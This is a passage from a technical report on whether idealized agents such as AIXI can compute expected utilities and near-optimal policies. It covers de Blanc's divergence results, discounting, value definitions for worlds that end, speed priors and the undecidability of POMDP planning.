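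The third step compares these utilities with the probabilities. Let $q(n)$ be the largest of the numbers $1/b(G(m))$ for $m$ from 1 to $n$. A program can compute $q$, so $B(n) > q(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. For each such $n$, let $u$ be one of the first $n$ programs whose output on $k$ is $B(n)$. The world $G(u)$ then contributes a term to the expected utility whose size is at least

$$b(G(u))\,B(n) > b(G(u))\,q(n) \ge 1.$$

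Since $B(n)$ grows without limit and any one world gives $k$ a single finite utility, infinitely many different worlds contribute such terms. The sum therefore can't converge, no matter what order we add the terms in.

The third step has a small gap. If program $m$ never halts on $k$, program $G(m)$ isn't valid, so $b(G(m))$ may be zero, which would leave $1/b(G(m))$ undefined. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that $G(m)$ may be invalid and asked whether the agent must give positive probability to invalid programs too. It doesn't have to, because the values of $b$ are fractions, so a program can check which ones are positive, and we can define $q$ using only those. The proof still works because $G(u)$ is valid, so $b(G(u))$ is positive.

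The weaker methods from earlier in the report don't help either. Easwaran's weak expectation requires that $x$ times the probability of a payoff larger than $x$ approach zero as $x$ grows. That condition fails here because there are infinitely many worlds, with payoffs that grow without limit, in which each world's probability is at least 1 divided by the size of its payoff.

Another commenter hoped the agent could still compare two actions by averaging the difference between their utilities, as Colyvan's method does, but suspected this would fail too. It does fail, at least when the actions are two untested inputs and the utility function has no upper limit. We can change the construction so that one input leads to the large utility and the other to a fixed one. Doing this for each input in turn gives infinitely many differences of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1, so the average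 difference doesn't exist.

### Policies and endless histories

De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. A world responds to each sequence of actions with a percept, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. The result holds even if the utility function isn't computable, as long as a program can find finite beginnings of percept sequences that guarantee a utility of at least 1, others that guarantee at least 2, and so on without limit.

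For example, suppose each percept is 0 or 1 and utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes. Any history that begins 1110 then has a utility of 3. The theorem applies to this function even though no program can compute it for every endless history, since after a long run of 1s the utility could still be large or zero.

The proof builds worlds that repeat everything the agent has seen so far and then produce a beginning that guarantees a large utility. The agent's observations were certain in these worlds, so learning from the observations can't make the worlds less probable. The agent's actions don't affect these worlds either, so they add the same large terms to every policy's expected utility. If utility is unbounded above in this sense, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded both above and below, every policy's expected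 utility is undefined.

The paper lists four ways to avoid this problem, the simplest of which is to use a bounded utility function. The agent could also consider fewer worlds, or its utility could depend on something other than its percepts. De Blanc calls the assumption that only percepts matter perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, because it is like caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than about the people themselves.

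The remaining option is a utility function that isn't computable. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's percepts, which is unbounded but, according to the paper, has a finite expectation. For computable policies, the expectation is finite if program $i$ has a weight of $2^{-i}$, because the percepts from that program need only about $2\log_2 i$ bits to describe. But it is infinite under the universal prior, because of the worlds that print one number and then zeros forever. There are about $2^j$ numbers with $j$ binary digits, and most of them need programs of about $j$ bits. Each has a universal weight of at least about $1/(2^j j^2)$, so together they add about $1/j$ to the average, and the sum over all $j$ is infinite.

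### Whether discounting helps

In the LessWrong dispute, one side held that discounting can't affect de Blanc's result, and PhilGoetz held that it removes the problem. They were partly discussing different papers. The 2007 paper doesn't involve time, since the agent makes one choice and receives one response, while PhilGoetz was writing about the 2009 paper, which involves endless sequences.

PhilGoetz proposed that utilities grow at most exponentially and that the agent discounts faster than they grow. Suppose that the reward at step $t$ is at most $c^t$ in size in every world and that $\gamma$ is less than $1/c$. The discounted total in any world is then at most

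$$1 + c\gamma + (c\gamma)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-c\gamma},$$

so the expectation exists under any prior. If rewards can grow by 2% per step and $\gamma$ is 0.95, for instance, the limit is about 32. With $\gamma = 0.99$ there is no limit, because rewards can grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

But the same $c$ must work for every world. Suppose world $n$ gives a reward of $n^t$ at step $t$. Rewards grow exponentially within each world, but at step 1 they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no limit across worlds. De Blanc's argument then applies to step 1 alone, and discounting fails there for the same reason it fails when every St Petersburg prize arrives at step 1. Worlds that give enormous rewards at step 1 and nothing later make the expectation diverge however steeply the agent discounts.

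Whether discounting helps therefore depends on whether each step's reward has a limit that holds in all worlds. If the limit at step $t$ is $m(t)$, weights such as $2^{-(t+1)}/m(t)$ always keep the total at or below 1. If even one step has no limit, the only weight that helps at that step is zero. One commenter suggested that we might expect limits because whatever happens in a bounded region of space and time may have only bounded value. Someone who accepts this can use discounting to avoid the theorem, but discounting then works by making total utility bounded, and de Blanc suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest way out.

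### PhilGoetz's counterexample

PhilGoetz also tried to refute the 2007 theorem with an example in which utility is unbounded but every expectation is finite. Utility equals the world's output. In world $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, action $k$ yields $(2(1-2^{-k}))^i$, which is less than $2^i$. World $i$ has probability $3/4^i$, so it adds less than $3/2^i$ to the expected utility of any action, and the total is less than 3.

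The arithmetic is correct, but we can't choose the set of worlds, because the theorem requires the agent to consider every computable function that fits its finitely many observations. One commenter pointed out that a function could agree with one of PhilGoetz's worlds on all the tested inputs and return $-k$ on every other input $k$. This function fits the same evidence but isn't in PhilGoetz's set, and he conceded the point.

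His example does show that an agent can have unbounded utility and finite expectations if it gives zero probability to most of the worlds that fit the evidence. PhilGoetz noted that the agent would then have to rule out, for example, the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except one. Many people would happily ignore that hypothesis, but an agent that gives it zero probability can never come to believe it, even if it sees the laws fail on that day.

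Another commenter thought that people oversell the theorem because its condition on the prior is strange. The agent must be able to compute a lower bound on the probability of program $n$, in case it turns out to be valid, without knowing whether it is. The theorem does depend on this condition. Let $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ be the valid worlds in some order, which no program can produce, and give $f_n$ a probability proportional to

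$$\frac{2^{-n}}{1 + \max_{j \le n} |U(f_n(j))|}.$$

Every valid world then has a positive probability. For any action $k$, the terms from world $k$ onwards are at most proportional to $2^{-n}$, so the expectation is finite even though utility is unbounded.

This prior makes a world less probable just because its outcomes are large, even if its program is short and fits all the evidence. That may be defensible, but priors that favour short programs don't penalise large outcomes this way. De Blanc's condition covers those priors, so it is less artificial than it looks.

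### Worlds that stop producing percepts

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent discounts them, and each step has finitely many possible actions and percepts, then the expected total exists under any prior, though it may still be hard to compute.

For a single known world that never ends, a program can compute the value of acting well if the world's probabilities and the discount function are computable. The agent considers each of the finitely many possible histories up to its effective horizon. The difficulty comes from averaging over all programs. Some programs print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. The universal mixture includes them because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, no algorithm can filter them out. If two programs have equal weight and one prints nothing after step 5, the probabilities of the percepts at step 6 add up to 1/2. Leike and Hutter informally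 interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world has ended.

The agent then needs a rule for the rewards it receives before the end. Marcus Hutter's original definition of AIXI uses what Leike and Hutter call the iterative value. It takes every history of length $m$, multiplies its discounted rewards so far by the probability of the whole history, adds up the results, and lets $m$ go to infinity. A history that ends before step $m$ contributes nothing to the sum, so in the limit only rewards in histories that last forever count.

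Iterative value can lead to absurd choices. Leike and Hutter describe a world in which one action yields a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The other yields $\varepsilon$, and the world continues forever with no further rewards. The iterative value of the first action is zero, so the agent prefers $\varepsilon$ to 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Iterative value can also make an agent indifferent among all policies. If the world has a 1% chance of ending at each step under every policy, the probability of it lasting $m$ steps is $0.99^m$, which approaches zero, so every policy has an iterative value of zero.

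Leike and Hutter propose using the recursive value instead, which counts each reward with the probability that the agent receives it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} d(t) \times (\text{expected reward at step } t),$$

where a world that has already ended adds nothing. In the example, the first action is now worth 1 and the second $\varepsilon$ (both multiplied by the weight of that step). If the world is sure to continue forever, the two definitions agree.

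The recursive value is also easier to approximate. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to it, so we can approach the value at the start from below by running more programs for more steps. Once the agent has made observations, it must divide by their probability, which it can also only approximate from below. The estimate rises when the agent finds more reward and falls when it finds more probability for its past observations, but it still converges, so the value is limit computable.

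With the iterative value, looking further ahead can also remove rewards that the agent has already counted, which makes the value hard to compute. Suppose we follow all histories up to step $m$ and assume that those still running will earn a reward of 1 at every later step. This optimistic estimate never rises as $m$ grows, and its limit is the iterative value. So the value is at least $q$ exactly when the estimate is at least $q$ for every $m$. But a program can approach each estimate only from below, so it must search to confirm that an estimate exceeds a given fraction. The claim that the value is at least $q$ therefore has the form "for all, there exists", which makes it $\Pi_2$. Leike and Hutter classify the iterative value as $\Pi_2$-computable, and in general no program's guesses converge to it.

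The recursive rule assigns zero value to everything after the world ends, which matters if rewards can be negative. In a world that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But if the world can end, the subtraction makes its end the best possible future instead of the worst. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin and colleagues that identifies suicidal behaviour in agents of this kind.

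### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops printing percepts may only mean that one hypothesis has stopped making predictions. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop when the agent is about to die. They propose instead treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, so that it could belong to any continuation of the history.

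They apply this to agents that maximize any continuous utility function of whole histories, which need not be a sum of rewards. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent has a set of them, one for each way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. It then evaluates a policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, this equals the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet:

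$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the agent's hypotheses definitely assign to histories with a utility of at least $b$.

For example, suppose that one history has probability 0.5 and utility 0.9, and another has probability 0.3 and utility 0.4. The remaining 0.2 of the probability is missing, and the worst possible history has utility 0.1. The agent is sure to get a utility of at least 0.1, gets at least 0.4 with probability 0.8, and gets 0.9 with probability 0.5. The integral is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.59$. We get the same answer if we assign the missing 0.2 to the worst history: $0.45 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.59$.

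If utility is a discounted sum of rewards that are never negative, and zero is a possible reward, the worst continuation is zero reward forever. The Choquet integral then equals the recursive value. But the two can differ if zero isn't a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a world with two actions, 1 and 2, each of which yields its own number as a reward. Action 2 also has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the values are:

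| Policy | Recursive value | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The recursive rule favours the safe action, while the Choquet integral favours the risky one. Every possible percept has a reward of at least 1, so the Choquet integral counts even the worst continuation after the interaction breaks off as giving a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that is really about to die would be making a serious mistake by taking the risky action.

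The ignorance reading has the advantage of keeping the value easy to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if $u$ is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable (able to be approximated from below), then the expected value at the start is lower semicomputable too. At every point in a history, the agent can count the lowest utility that any continuation would give. This guaranteed amount cannot fall as the history grows, so new percepts never force the agent to lower its estimate.

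Under the death reading, if rewards can be negative, a history that ends early may have more utility than its worst continuation. An agent that has counted such a history as finished may then have to lower its estimate when another percept arrives, so the value is not lower semicomputable in general.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that this doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's results about approximating AIXI, for which limit computability is enough. They also grant that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One alternative is Solomonoff's normalization, which roughly means ignoring programs that have stopped and rescaling the remaining predictions at each step to add up to 1. Leike shows that the resulting probabilities are limit computable. If we instead start by removing every program that will ever stop, the probabilities aren't limit computable for some choices of programming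 language, because we would have to know in advance which programs go on forever.

### Smaller sets of worlds

An agent can avoid some of these difficulties by not treating all computable worlds alike. One way is to use a speed prior, which gives less weight to worlds that take long to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber published the idea in 2002. In a 2016 version by Daniel Filan and colleagues, a program of length $s$ that takes $\tau$ steps to print a string adds $2^{-s}/\tau$ to the string's probability.

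Dividing by the running time ensures that programs that need more than $T$ steps can add at most $1/T$ in total, so we can find the probability to within 0.01 by running programs for 100 steps. A machine can read at most 100 bits of a program in that time, so there are finitely many cases to check. But there may be as many as $2^{100}$, so the speed prior is computable but not practical in this form.

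The drawback is that this prior has a weaker guarantee than the universal prior. Leike reports that it learns to predict well in any world whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the history. If such a world is deterministic, the number of mistakes in the first $n$ steps grows at most in proportion to $\log n$, whereas under the universal prior it eventually stops growing. Worlds whose probabilities take longer to estimate still have some weight, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

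A speed prior can make the average finite even when utility is unbounded, but only under a strong assumption. Suppose each program prints a single payoff and stops. If no payoff exceeds the number of steps its program runs, each program adds at most $2^{-s}$ to the average, so the total is at most 1. But if a program can write its payoff in ordinary digits, it can print a 1 followed by $m$ zeros in little more than $m$ steps. Such a program's weight falls only as a power of $m$, while its payoff grows as $10^m$, so the average is infinite again.

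The agent could also restrict itself to programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop starts. All of these programs halt, and another program can list them. If the agent gives them computable weights with a known tail bound, it can compute the expected total of bounded, discounted rewards to any accuracy. But by the diagonal argument in the first section, every such list leaves out some computable worlds. If the agent lives in one of those worlds, the limit on its mistakes no longer holds.

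Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, considers a much smaller set of worlds. It assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. This leaves out any world with hidden memory, such as one with a door that opens only after the agent enters a code. Laplace's rule, a formula for predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias, covers an even smaller set.

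| Set of worlds or prior | Can a program compute the probabilities? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | Only approach them from below | No computable world |
| Speed prior | Yes | Guarantees for worlds that take too long to compute |
| Programs with fixed loops | Yes, with computable weights | Some computable worlds, as with any list of programs that always halt |
| Markov decision processes | Yes, if the agent's prior over them is computable | Worlds in which earlier events still matter |
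| Laplace's rule | Yes | Every pattern except a fixed frequency |

If utility is unbounded, choosing a smaller set of worlds doesn't always make the average finite. Short programs with fixed loops can still print enormous payoffs, so weights that depend only on program length can make the average infinite. But the agent can now run every world on its list and see how large the payoffs are. This lets it compute, up to a constant factor, the prior that avoided de Blanc's theorem by making high-payoff worlds improbable. No program could compute that prior for the full set of worlds. The agent still has to decide whether it has any reason to believe those probabilities.

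## Choosing an action from approximate values

Suppose the agent has settled on its worlds, probabilities and discount function, and can compute the expected utility of every action to any accuracy. To choose an action, it still has to compare numbers that it knows only approximately.

If two actions are worth 0.62 and 0.63, estimates with errors below 0.005 are enough to show which is better, because the first estimate must be below 0.625 and the second above it. But if both are worth exactly 0.62, the comparison never ends, because the agent can't rule out a difference in some later digit.

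### Ties and the halting problem

No algorithm can detect every tie. Given a program $P$, let action $a$ give no reward, and let action $b$ give a reward of 1 at the step when $P$ halts. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of $b$ is $\gamma^t$ if $P$ halts at step $t$ and 0 if it never halts. We can compute this value to within any error $\varepsilon$ by running $P$ until it halts or reaches a step $n$ where $\gamma^n < \varepsilon$. The two actions tie exactly when $P$ runs forever, so an algorithm that detected every tie would solve the halting problem.

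In this example, the agent doesn't need to detect the tie, because it can always choose $b$, which is never worse than $a$. A small change makes the optimal choice itself uncomputable. Let $a$ yield 1 at the step when $P$ halts if $P$ outputs 0, and let $b$ yield 1 at that step if $P$ outputs 1. Both values are still computable. Suppose that some program $C$ always halts and picks an exactly optimal action for every $P$. By Kleene's theorem from the previous section, we can write a $P$ that runs $C$ on $P$, outputs 1 if $C$ picks $a$, and outputs 0 if $C$ picks $b$. This $P$ halts because $C$ does, but only the action that $C$ rejected yields 1, so $C$ can't exist.

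However, mistakes of this kind lose little utility when the payoff comes late. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if $P$ hasn't halted before step 459, the two values differ by less than 0.01, so an agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can choose either action. An agent with finitely many actions can compute each value with an error below $\varepsilon/2$ and take the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for the best action is less than $\varepsilon/2$ too low, and the estimate for the chosen action is less than $\varepsilon/2$ too high. The choice is therefore $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning its value is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable.

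### From single choices to policies

An agent that acts repeatedly can lose a little at every step. Suppose it always chooses between rewards of 1 and 0.995, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it tolerates a loss of 0.01 per choice, it may take the smaller reward every time and lose 0.5 in total. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) prove that if each choice loses at most $\beta$, the whole policy loses at most $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so keeping each loss below 0.0001 here keeps the total below 0.01.

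Leike and Hutter call a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if its remaining value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every possible history. To prove that such policies are no harder to find than the values, they have the agent choose the action with the highest estimated value at each step, with errors below $\varepsilon/2$. As written, this limits only the loss from a single choice. Limiting the losses at successive steps to $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/4$, $\varepsilon/8$ and so on fixes the problem. Leike and Hutter point out that the tolerance can shrink at any computable rate without making the policy harder to compute.

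An exactly optimal policy can break ties using a fixed order of preference among actions. The right action is strictly better than every action before it in the order and at least as good as every action after it. If the values are computable, a program can eventually confirm the first condition when it is true and refute the second when it is false. It can't always decide both, but it can keep guessing the first action in the order that it hasn't yet found to be worse than another. The guesses eventually settle on the right action, though the program can't always tell when they have stopped changing.

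Leike and Hutter show that if the values are $\Delta_n$, then some optimal policy is $\Delta_{n+1}$ and some $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is $\Delta_n$. Exact optimality therefore raises the difficulty by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The values are $\Delta_1$ when the agent knows its world, the world is computable and sure never to end, and the discount function is computable. In that case, a program can compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

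Choosing an action is harder for AIXI, which maximizes expected discounted reward under a universal prior, because its values aren't computable. The table gives Leike and Hutter's results for an infinite future with discounting. If a world ends, the recursive value counts the rewards received before the end, while the iterative value ignores them.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
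| Knows its computable, never-ending world | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI with recursive value | $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$, $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI with iterative value | $\Delta_4$, $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_3$, $\Pi_2$-hard |

The $\Delta$ entries are upper bounds on the difficulty. A policy is $\Sigma_1$-hard if a program with access to it could answer every $\Sigma_1$ question, including whether any given program halts. These hardness results are lower bounds, and they hold for particular universal machines, which serve as the programming language that determines the prior. With the recursive value, $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is limit computable, so it meets Leike and Hutter's minimum requirement for an ideal agent.

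### Why AIXI is not computable

AIXI itself is not computable for any choice of universal machine, though this is a weaker lower bound. Leike and Hutter prove it by using the agent's own policy against it.

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. We could then write a world that simulates this policy and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows it, and 1 at every step from the agent's first deviation onwards. This world is computable, so the universal prior gives it some positive weight $w$.

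AIXI follows its policy in this world and receives no reward. It learns to predict the rewards that its actions bring, so the value it expects from continuing (on a scale from 0 to 1) approaches zero. But the adversarial world has predicted every observation correctly, so its weight is still at least $w$. Deviating would earn the maximum reward in that world, so the expected value of deviating is at least $w$. Once the value of continuing falls below $w$, an optimal agent must deviate, but AIXI never deviates from its own policy. This contradiction shows that no program computes the policy.

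An agent that tolerates losses larger than $w$ could ignore the adversarial world. But for some universal machines, even a generous tolerance isn't enough. Leike and Hutter construct one that gives weight 1/2 to a world in which the agent's observations encode a number $n$ before its final choice. One action pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if program $n$ halts, and otherwise the world ends without another reward. The rest of the prior has a weight of only 1/8, so the better action wins by at least

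$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac18 = \tfrac18.$$

An agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best value would therefore solve the halting problem. An agent that tolerates small losses doesn't need to detect ties, but here the values of the two actions are far apart and the agent can't compute them.

### Infinitely many actions

With finitely many actions, computable values are enough for an $\varepsilon$-optimal choice. With infinitely many, they aren't.

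The lack of a best action is not the main obstacle, because an agent can still choose one that is nearly optimal. In the first section's example, where action $n$ pays $1 - 1/n$, action 101 pays within 0.01 of the upper limit. The agent can choose it because it knows that no action pays more than 1 and how fast the payoffs approach 1.

Now let action 0 have value 1/2. For $n \ge 1$, let action $n$ have value 1 if a given program $P$ halts within $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The agent can find the exact value of any action $n$ by running $P$ for at most $n$ steps. Suppose some program $Q$ could choose an action within 1/4 of the best for every $P$. If $P$ never halts, $Q$ must choose action 0, because every other action has value 0. If $P$ halts, some action has value 1, so $Q$ can't choose action 0. The choice would therefore reveal whether $P$ halts. No program can determine this for every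 $P$, so $Q$ can't exist.

Removing the safe action doesn't help. If $P$ halts, the agent must then choose an $n$ at least as large as the halting time. We could run $P$ for $n$ steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, we would know that it never will.

Discounting doesn't help either. Every payoff can arrive at the same step, because running $P$ for $n$ steps is part of the agent's calculation and takes no time in the world. A discount function would then multiply all the payoffs by the same number.

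The agent can approach the best attainable value from below by trying more and more actions, but it can't tell whether a better action remains untried. It could start with action 0 and switch if it finds that $P$ has halted. But an agent that has to act once must eventually stop searching.

### A grid or a budget

The agent can avoid an endless search if similar actions have similar values. Suppose an action is a fraction between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on research, and changing the share by $\delta$ changes the value by at most $5\delta$. Every share is within 0.001 of one of the 501 shares 0, 0.002, 0.004, ..., 1, so restricting the choice to these loses at most 0.005 in value. If the agent computes their values with errors below 0.0025 and chooses the share with the highest estimate, its total loss is less than 0.01.

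This works for any computable value function on a computably compact set of actions. A set is compact if every collection of open regions that covers it includes finitely many that together cover it. *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* calls a set computably compact if a program can take any list of regions that covers the set and find a number $n$ such that the first $n$ regions cover it. The agent can list small regions within which the value hardly varies, stop when they cover all the actions, and evaluate one action from each.

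The numbered actions in the halting example don't form a compact set. We could make the set compact by adding a limit action, whose value is the limit of action $n$'s value as $n$ grows. But that value would be 1 if $P$ ever halts and 0 otherwise, so no program could compute it for every $P$.

Searching a grid takes much more computation when an action has several parts. With three independent shares instead of one, the same spacing requires about 126 million combinations. The agent also doesn't try to find the exact best action, because it may not be computable. In 1959, Specker constructed a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 that doesn't reach its maximum at any computable number.

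Without continuity, the agent can limit its search, for example to the first 1,000 actions. It can then find a nearly best action among those, but it has no guarantee about the others. In the halting example, if $P$ halts at step 1,001, the agent will choose action 0 and lose 1/2. With a higher limit, the same failure occurs for programs that halt later.

### Planning when the agent can see the state

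Even with two actions at every step, an agent that acts forever has infinitely many policies. Discounting helps because policies that agree up to the effective horizon have nearly the same value, so the agent needs to compare only finitely many beginnings. But the number of beginnings is still enormous. With two actions, two possible percepts and $\gamma = 0.9$, a horizon of 66 steps allows about $5 \times 10^{39}$ histories.

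The task is easier in a Markov decision process, where everything that matters about the past is in the current state and the agent can see that state. If there are finitely many states, the agent can use value iteration. It starts with $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state $s$ and repeatedly computes

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h-1}(s')\Big],$$

which is the best discounted total it can expect over $h$ steps. Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $\Pr(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$.

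Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of a hill. Resting there pays 1. Climbing pays nothing, but has a 50% chance of taking the agent to the top, where it receives 2 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, value iteration gives:

| Steps counted | At the top | Rest first | Climb first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
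| No limit | 20 | 15.7 | 16.4 |

An agent rests if it looks three steps ahead and climbs if it looks four or more. The cut-off formula for geometric discounting gives the number of rounds needed, which is 917 for $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.01. With 100 states and two actions, each round takes about 20,000 multiplications, so the whole calculation takes about 18 million.

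Ties aren't a problem in such a world if the rewards, probabilities and $\gamma$ are all rational numbers. At least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many policies of this kind. The agent can compute the value of each exactly by solving linear equations, then compare the resulting fractions.

Value iteration updates every state in every round, so it can't complete a round if there are infinitely many states. Kearns and colleagues avoid this with a planner that needs only a simulator. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns the reward and a next state sampled with the right probabilities. From the current state, the planner tries each action $C$ times, tries each action $C$ times from every resulting state, and continues to a depth of $H$ steps. It then works backwards through this tree, averaging over the sampled next states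 for each action and taking the best action at each state.

The required number of samples depends on the range of the values and the desired accuracy, as with the random stopping times earlier, but not on the number of states. The planner uses only the average value of the possible next states, which a small sample can estimate well even if it represents the states themselves badly. The planner works only for the current state, so the agent must run it again after each step. Kearns and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most $\varepsilon$ from every state.

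The drawback is the size of the tree, which has about $(kC)^H$ branches for $k$ actions. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas in the theorem give a depth $H$ of 101 and about 9 trillion samples per action ($C$), so the tree has more than $10^{1300}$ branches. Sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root. The planner can also merge branches that reach the same state at the same depth.

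Some exponential growth is unavoidable for any planner that can learn about the world only through a simulator. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a world shaped like a branching tree, in which each action leads to one of two new states. The only reward is at a randomly chosen endpoint at depth $H$, and nothing along the way indicates where it is, so the planner must make on the order of $2^H$ calls to the simulator. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about $10^{138}$ calls. Value iteration does no better in this world, since the tree has about $2^{H+1}$ states.

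### Planning when the state is hidden

Often the agent can't see the state directly. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be working or broken, and a sensor reports its condition correctly 80% of the time. After one report that the machine is broken, the agent should believe this with probability 0.8. After a second such report, the probability rises to 16/17. Two hidden states can therefore lead to infinitely many beliefs, and the best action may differ for each. Researchers call such a world a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

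*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can determine in every case whether a POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. This holds with or without discounting.

The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that move randomly between finitely many states as they read a string of symbols. No program can decide, for every such machine and threshold, whether some string makes the machine accept with a probability above the threshold. If we treat each symbol as an action and give the agent no informative observations, a plan is a string. An agent that could always tell whether some plan's expected utility exceeds a threshold could then also answer the question about strings.

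This result is consistent with the earlier one about known worlds. A POMDP with finitely many states and computable probabilities is a computable world that never ends, so by Leike and Hutter's theorem, a program can compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal discounted policy. It can also compute the best attainable value to any accuracy. If this value is above or below the threshold, increasingly accurate estimates will eventually show which. With discounting, the threshold question is therefore undecidable only because the value may equal the threshold exactly, which is again a problem of ties.

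Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible. Suppose the agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so that the best total equals the highest probability of ever reaching it. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) credits Madani, Hanks and Condon with a 2003 proof that no program can approximate this probability in general. Even if we know that the probability is either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no program can always determine which. Although the total is at most 1, the agent may need arbitrarily long plans to get close to the best total.

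The difficulty depends on exactly what we ask:

| Question about a world with hidden states | Can a program answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can the agent's value over a fixed number of steps exceed a threshold? | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| What is the best discounted value, to within $\varepsilon$? | Yes |
| Is the best discounted value above a threshold? | Not in general |
| What is the highest probability of ever reaching a goal, to within $\varepsilon$? | Not in general |
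| Can the agent reach the goal with probability 1? | Yes, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Not in general |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that a program can solve in exponential time.

Many practical planners for discounted POMDPs use something like the grid above. They compute values at a finite set of beliefs and use them to estimate the values at other beliefs, which is possible because the best value varies continuously with the belief. Another approach is to search only a restricted class of strategies, such as those with limited memory. Kearns, Mansour and Ng do this in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. If the class isn't too complex, the time required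 to find a nearly best strategy in it doesn't depend on the number of states. As with a search budget, the guarantee covers only strategies in the class.

### Best replies to a program

In a repeated game, two players play the same game again and again, and each can base a move on everything that has happened so far. If one player's strategy is a program, the other player faces a computable world, and a best reply is an optimal policy in that world.

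Finding a best reply to a program is trivial if the game has a known, finite number of rounds, as Megiddo and Wigderson showed in 1986. In some infinitely repeated games, however, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* reports that Knoblauch proved this in 1994 for players who care about their long-run average payoff. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, prove it for a large class of games with discounting. This class includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

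Nachbar and Zame wanted to know whether Turing machines avoid a problem with finite automata, which have limited memory. Every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out has a best reply that another automaton can carry out, but an automaton may not be able to find that reply. A Turing machine can always find it, they explain. But if the opponent can also use a Turing machine, there may be no computable best reply.

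A simpler game than the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent says 0 or 1 in each round, and its answer has no immediate effect on its payoff. The opponent treats the answer in round $n$ as a guess at the output of program $n$. The opponent runs all the programs in parallel and handles at most one result per round. Whenever a program halts with output 0 or 1, the opponent gives the agent a payoff of 1 if the guess for that program was right.

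A best reply exists, but no program can produce one. It exists because the agent only needs to guess right for every program that outputs 0 or 1, and can say anything for the others. If a program could produce such a reply, we could write another program that works out what the agent will guess about it and outputs the other digit. That guess would be wrong and the agent would lose a payment, so the reply wouldn't be a best one.

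With discounting, the agent can still compute an $\varepsilon$-best reply by ignoring programs that halt after the effective horizon. The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because each move also changes the immediate payoff.

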